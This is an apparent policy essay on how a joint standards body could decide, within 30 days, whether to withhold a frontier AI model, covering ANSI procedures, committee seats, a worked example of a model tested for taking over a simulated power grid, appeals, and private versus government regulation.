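A joint body that applied ANSI's rules unchanged to withholding decisions would take too long to decide and would reveal too much. A standard for saw guards covers every saw of its type, including future ones, whereas a withholding decision covers one AI model, whose developer, customers and rivals already know what they could gain or lose from the decision. A committee can also publish its test for a saw guard, but a full account of how a model broke into a power grid's control system could help someone repeat the attack.

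### Rules and cases

US law treats general rules and individual cases differently. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a city had to hear landowners before charging each of them part of the cost of paving a street. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, the Court let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing the owners. The charge on one plot depends on facts its owner knows best, while people can influence a citywide rule by voting.

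ANSI designed its requirements for writing rules. They bring people with a stake in the outcome onto the committee, because the makers and users of saws know things that a neutral panel would miss. In an individual case, that stake is a reason to keep someone off the panel. An AI developer can usefully help write a test for hacking ability, but if it also votes on whether a rival's model passed, it faces the same temptation to hurt a competitor as the McDonnell & Miller vice president who helped interpret the boiler code against Hydrolevel.

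A joint body could therefore divide the work between a rules committee and a small case panel. The committee, following ANSI's full process, would decide in advance which dangers to test for, how to test for them and what result counts as a failure. The panel would then apply those rules to each model. Workplace safety already works roughly this way. A private committee writes the helmet standard, and government inspectors decide whether a particular employer has complied. Nobody seems to have tried this on frontier models, so it would need trials before anyone relied on it.

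The rules committee would choose the pass mark before it knew whose model would fail, which makes it harder to aim a rule at one company. But a model may turn out to have a dangerous ability that the committee never listed. The case panel could then hold the model for 30 days while the committee votes on a provisional threshold. ANSI's two-week ballot would be quick enough for this vote. If the committee adopted nothing, the hold would end. Ending the hold could let a dangerous model out, but without such a limit the panel could make up a new objection to any model it disliked.

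The committee would also have to define what counts as a model. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* for regulating companies rather than models, because developers update their models' weights almost weekly and may eventually change them continuously. At that pace, a case panel's approval could be out of date within days. The committee could require a new review whenever an update raises a model's score on a listed test by more than a set amount, but someone would still have to check the developer's figures between reviews.

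Until a law gave the panel authority, it could only publish its finding and let the developer decide whether to act on it, because an agreement among competing developers to obey the panel would carry a serious antitrust risk.

### Why ANSI's timetable does not fit

The 30-day window in Hassabis's plan matches the month the US government has pushed for, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The Indian Express's *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* describes the window as longer than most voluntary evaluations but shorter than many regulatory reviews.

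The table adds up the waiting periods, in calendar days, in ANSI's process for a new standard. It does not include time for drafting, testing, answering comments, voting or an appeal inside the standards body.

| Step | Simplest case | Contested case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the project | 30 | 30 |
| Meeting about a claimed conflict or duplication | 0 | Up to 90 |
| Shortest public review | 30 | 30 |
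| Second review after a substantive change | 0 | 30 |
| Time to appeal to ANSI after approval | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 60 | Up to 201 |

The project notice alone takes all 30 days. Even if a standards body could run the notice and the public review at the same time, the last comments would arrive on day 30, leaving no time to answer them or vote.

The rules committee can take longer because it works before any model arrives, but Hassabis wants tests updated perhaps every quarter. The simplest ANSI revision would leave 31 of the roughly 91 days in a quarter for drafting, replies and voting. ANSI waives the project notice for standards under continuous maintenance, which would leave 61 days. That might be enough to change a pass mark that few people dispute, but probably not to settle an argument about a new kind of test. The secret questions in a test could change without a vote, as long as they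 followed a published method.

### Who writes the rules

Each standards body has to define interest categories that suit its subject. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) finds that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies sometimes apply it in very different ways. For frontier AI, seven categories would cover most of the people with a direct stake.

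| Interest category | Main stake |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Their own sales, and their rivals' |
| Business users | Access to good models, and no sudden loss of it |
| Cloud investors | Income from computing power and from shares in AI developers |
| Security defenders | Time to fix flaws, and access to models that find them |
| Open-model makers | Freedom to publish weights |
| Workers | Their jobs, and the safety of the systems they operate |
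| The public | Protection from attacks and accidents, and the benefits of new products |

With three seats each, every category would hold 14% of a 21-seat committee, well below ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards, but alliances would matter more than any single category. AI developers, business users and cloud investors would often gain from an early release, and together they would have nine votes. A two-thirds rule requires 14 votes, so those nine could block a strict threshold. Security defenders, workers and the public would also have nine votes and could block a lenient one. Even with the open-model makers' three votes, either alliance would need some votes from the other to win.

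That is roughly the purpose of consensus. But if the committee deadlocked over its first threshold, the panel would have no threshold to apply, which would benefit anyone who wanted no limit. The committee could appoint a neutral outsider in advance to choose between the final proposals if members had not agreed by a fixed date.

On 19 November 2026, seven large US companies that use AI launched America's AI Deployer Council. They were FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. In an open letter, they complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). John Bailey, an adviser to the council, said that AI developers must report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses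 have to manage the risk. He also worried about a "kill switch", because suddenly shutting down a model for safety reasons could create new dangers at companies that had built it into critical systems.

A standards body would therefore not need nominal members to fill its business-user seats. But the council represents seven very large companies, and a clinic or a small manufacturer may want different things. Software firms that build AI into their own products, including Atlassian, Salesforce and Twilio, had already formed a separate AI Integrators Council in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). The three seats could go to a large company, a software firm and a small business.

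Some companies fit more than one category. JPMorgan could ask for one seat as a business user and another as a security defender, because it helped found the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which coordinates responses to cyberattacks and other threats. In the summer of 2026 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the alliance were approaching more than 40 companies in finance, energy, water and other industries about joint work on AI risks, according to CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. Google develops models, sells cloud computing and owns part of Anthropic. The rules committee should give each company, together with everything its parent owns, one category and at most one vote.

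### One model in thirty days

Suppose an AI developer called Alder wants to release a new model. The rules committee has already decided that a model fails if, with its safeguards on, it takes control of a simulated power-grid network in more than 5% of attempts. A release needs six votes from the nine-member case panel.

On day 1, Alder gives the body access to its model and test results. The body publishes a notice that names Alder, the kind of danger under review and the date of the decision, but does not describe any attack. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposed a more private version of this step in November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, developers would confidentially notify a regulator, and a risk assessment could lead to different levels of access for different users. Telling only a regulator would protect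 Alder's launch plans better, but grid operators and hospitals would not know to send in evidence.

The body chooses the panel on days 2 and 3. It draws nine names by lot from a standing list of 30 and publishes them, along with each person's employer and sponsors. Anyone who works for, advises or owns shares in Alder or a rival steps down and is replaced. Alder and the representatives of the interest categories can challenge those who remain. The list would need many people with no ties to the industry, and the IEEE had trouble finding such people in the 802.20 dispute.

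From day 4 to day 10, two teams test the model without seeing each other's results, so that one team's mistake is less likely to decide the case. The model takes control of the network in 12 of 100 attempts. This is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed at least 12 times in fewer than one in 200 such tests.

On day 11, the body sends Alder the full findings. One representative with a security clearance from each interest category gets a version without the steps of the attack. The public learns only that the model exceeded the limit on one test.

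Everyone has until day 15 to object in writing. Alder questions the accuracy of the test, saying the simulated network lacks a software fix that most grid operators have installed. The security defenders answer that many small utilities have not installed it. Business users want access so they can check their own software. A maker of open models doubts that withholding would achieve anything, arguing that anyone can already download something nearly as capable. ANSI's rule that every objector gets a written answer with reasons is useful here, because the panel might otherwise address only the technical point.

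From day 16 to day 19, the teams repeat the test on a network that has the fix. The model succeeds in 28 of 400 attempts, or 7%. A model with a true rate of 5% would do at least that well about one time in 20, so this result is less conclusive than the earlier one. If the rules committee has not said how many attempts to run and how certain the panel must be, each side can argue for whatever figures suit it.

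By day 21, the panel has answered every objection and published the answers without the dangerous details. It hears Alder and the category representatives on day 22, partly in private, and votes on day 24. Five members favour release and four oppose it, so Alder is one vote short and the model stays off general sale. The panel votes eight to one to let grid operators and their security suppliers use the model.

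The remaining six days are for appeals. Even if the panel had approved the release, Alder would have had to wait until day 30, because an appeal by people at risk would be of little use once Alder had published the model's weights.

### Records, expiry and appeals

The panel cannot publish everything, but it can keep a sealed record of the test logs, objections, answers and votes. Outside auditors, the relevant government agencies and the people who hear appeals could read it. The body would open it after perhaps two years, unless a new panel found the contents still dangerous. Biometric Update notes that the US government's order against Fable 5 raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review that evidence. With a sealed record, reviewers could check the evidence and discover a bad decision.

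The decision on Alder's model would expire after 90 days. Expiry should lead to a new vote, not automatic release; otherwise, members who had favoured release could get it by waiting. The new panel would ask whether the reasons for withholding the model still held, since small utilities might have installed the fix by then, or a rival might have published a similar model. If the panel failed to vote on time, the case would pass to the appeal panel, so that nobody could gain by preventing a vote. However, at the error rates assumed earlier for a nine-member panel, four independent reviews a year would raise the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 0.3% to about 1.2%.

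ANSI's appeal rules would need more changes than its objection rules. ANSI only requires standards bodies to hear procedural complaints, but Alder should also be able to appeal if the panel misapplied the test, for example by counting an attempt in which the model only read data from the network. A complaint that the 5% limit is too strict would go to the rules committee. Otherwise, the appeal panel could rewrite the rules for one company, as the International Code Council's board did when it moved disputed energy requirements into appendices.

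People exposed to a release need a different change, because before an attack almost nobody could provide the proof of harm that ANSI requires. The representatives of security defenders, workers and the public should therefore be able to appeal without proving individual harm. Three people from outside the list of 30 could hear both kinds of appeal in the last six days. They could order a new vote, but not replace the panel's judgement with their own.

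If a model is already on sale, the panel could suspend it first and hold a hearing within, say, ten days, but Bailey worries about this kind of shutdown. The order against Fable 5 shows how a narrow restriction can become broad. According to Biometric Update, the government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the model for everyone for 18 days. A panel that wanted to exempt hospitals or grid operators would need a way to identify them before the emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic already verify some users of their most advanced cyber capabilities, but each applies its own criteria, and the rules committee could write common ones.

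### Where the design could still fail

Packing would be much harder than it was at the National Fire Protection Association, because the steel producers' 230 recruits could not have added a vote to a committee with fixed seats. Drawing the case panel by lot also makes packing harder. If six of the 30 people on the list secretly favoured Alder, all six would have to be drawn to force a release by themselves, which would happen about once in 7,000 draws. The six-vote rule protects the public from a wrong release, but it makes sabotage by a competitor easier because four votes are enough to block a release. Six people who secretly favoured a rival would get at least four seats in about one draw in 20.

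The choice of the 30 people on the list matters more than the lottery. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose the list for the standards body they are planning, a lottery could not make the people drawn from it independent of those companies.

The procedure would not eliminate capture by expertise, because Alder's engineers know their model best and AI developers would help write the tests. Ball similarly argues that government regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. Separate testing teams would catch some mistakes, but both teams could miss a flaw that only Alder's engineers understood.

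Delays in individual cases would mostly disappear, because a case would pass to someone else if a deadline were missed. Rule changes could still be delayed, because eight of the rules committee's 21 members could block any change and leave an outdated threshold in force.

Unequal resources would also remain a problem, and the short timetable would make it worse. In Alder's case, outsiders have only four days to respond after receiving the findings. JPMorgan or Google could assign a team of specialists overnight, while a union or a patients' group probably could not. A fixed fee for each review, paid by AI developers, could fund permanent technical staff for the worker and public representatives. The developers would be funding their own critics, so they should have no say in hiring the staff or spending the money.

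The panel could also meet every deadline, answer every objection and still be wrong. Trials held before the body has any power could show how often this happens. The organisers could give two panels the same file and compare their decisions. If members err independently one time in five, the two panels should disagree about a safe model roughly 16% of the time. Much more disagreement would suggest that the result depended too heavily on which members were drawn. Close agreement would prove little, however, if both panels had relied on the same bad test, so the trials should include older models whose effects after release are well known.

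### Private regulators or public authority

Ball would leave most of these procedural choices to competing private bodies. Under his 2025 proposal, a government commission would license these bodies to set safety standards, and AI developers could choose whether to seek certification. Each body would conduct annual audits of the developers it certified. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm their users caused by misusing a model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

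Under the proposal, the private bodies would face "minimal regulations or restrictions" on how they work. Ball expects advanced AI to change regulation itself, for example by letting software monitor developers continuously, and thinks competition would show which methods work. To discourage lax certification, the government could revoke a body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Ball also suggests limiting conflicts of interest by requiring the bodies' employees to sell their shares in AI developers and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards.

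He has a good argument against fixing every detail now, since a procedure written for human testers and 30-day reviews could soon be obsolete. But his plan gives little protection to outsiders. People harmed by misuse would lose the right to sue a certified developer, in exchange for safety standards they had no right to comment on. The threat of revocation might also be weak if one body certified all the leading developers, because the government would have to remove protection from all of them at once. The plan also does not settle who may withhold a model, since a developer without a certificate could still release one and accept the legal risk. The commission could fix part of this by requiring notice, written answers and appeals as conditions of a licence, while leaving testing methods open.

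Other critics want governments to make these decisions, because a private body has no mandate to impose losses or dangers on people who never agreed to its rules. A government can also punish companies that disobey, which would meet Wheeler's objection to voluntary schemes. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to make testing before release a condition of access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). On 10 November, Australia announced plans for a regulator that would use "significant penalties" to enforce safety and security rules on frontier AI companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

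Ball replies that a central regulator would attract lobbying from AI developers and from every profession that AI threatens, such as lawyers who want a human to check AI's legal work. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly. The agency that enforces US export controls on AI chips is underfunded even though both parties support its work. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The order against Fable 5 gives some support to the concern about White House control.

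These objections apply more strongly to an agency that writes the technical rules than to one that only applies them. A government could take over the case panel, with a right of appeal to a court, and leave the rules to a private committee with open procedures. The panel's decisions would then bind AI developers by law, so they would not depend on a promise among rivals that could break antitrust law. The private committee would still have great influence, because its thresholds would decide most cases. But governments will need to get thresholds from somewhere. Australia's announcement, for example, leaves the question of which companies and models its rules will cover to later consultation.
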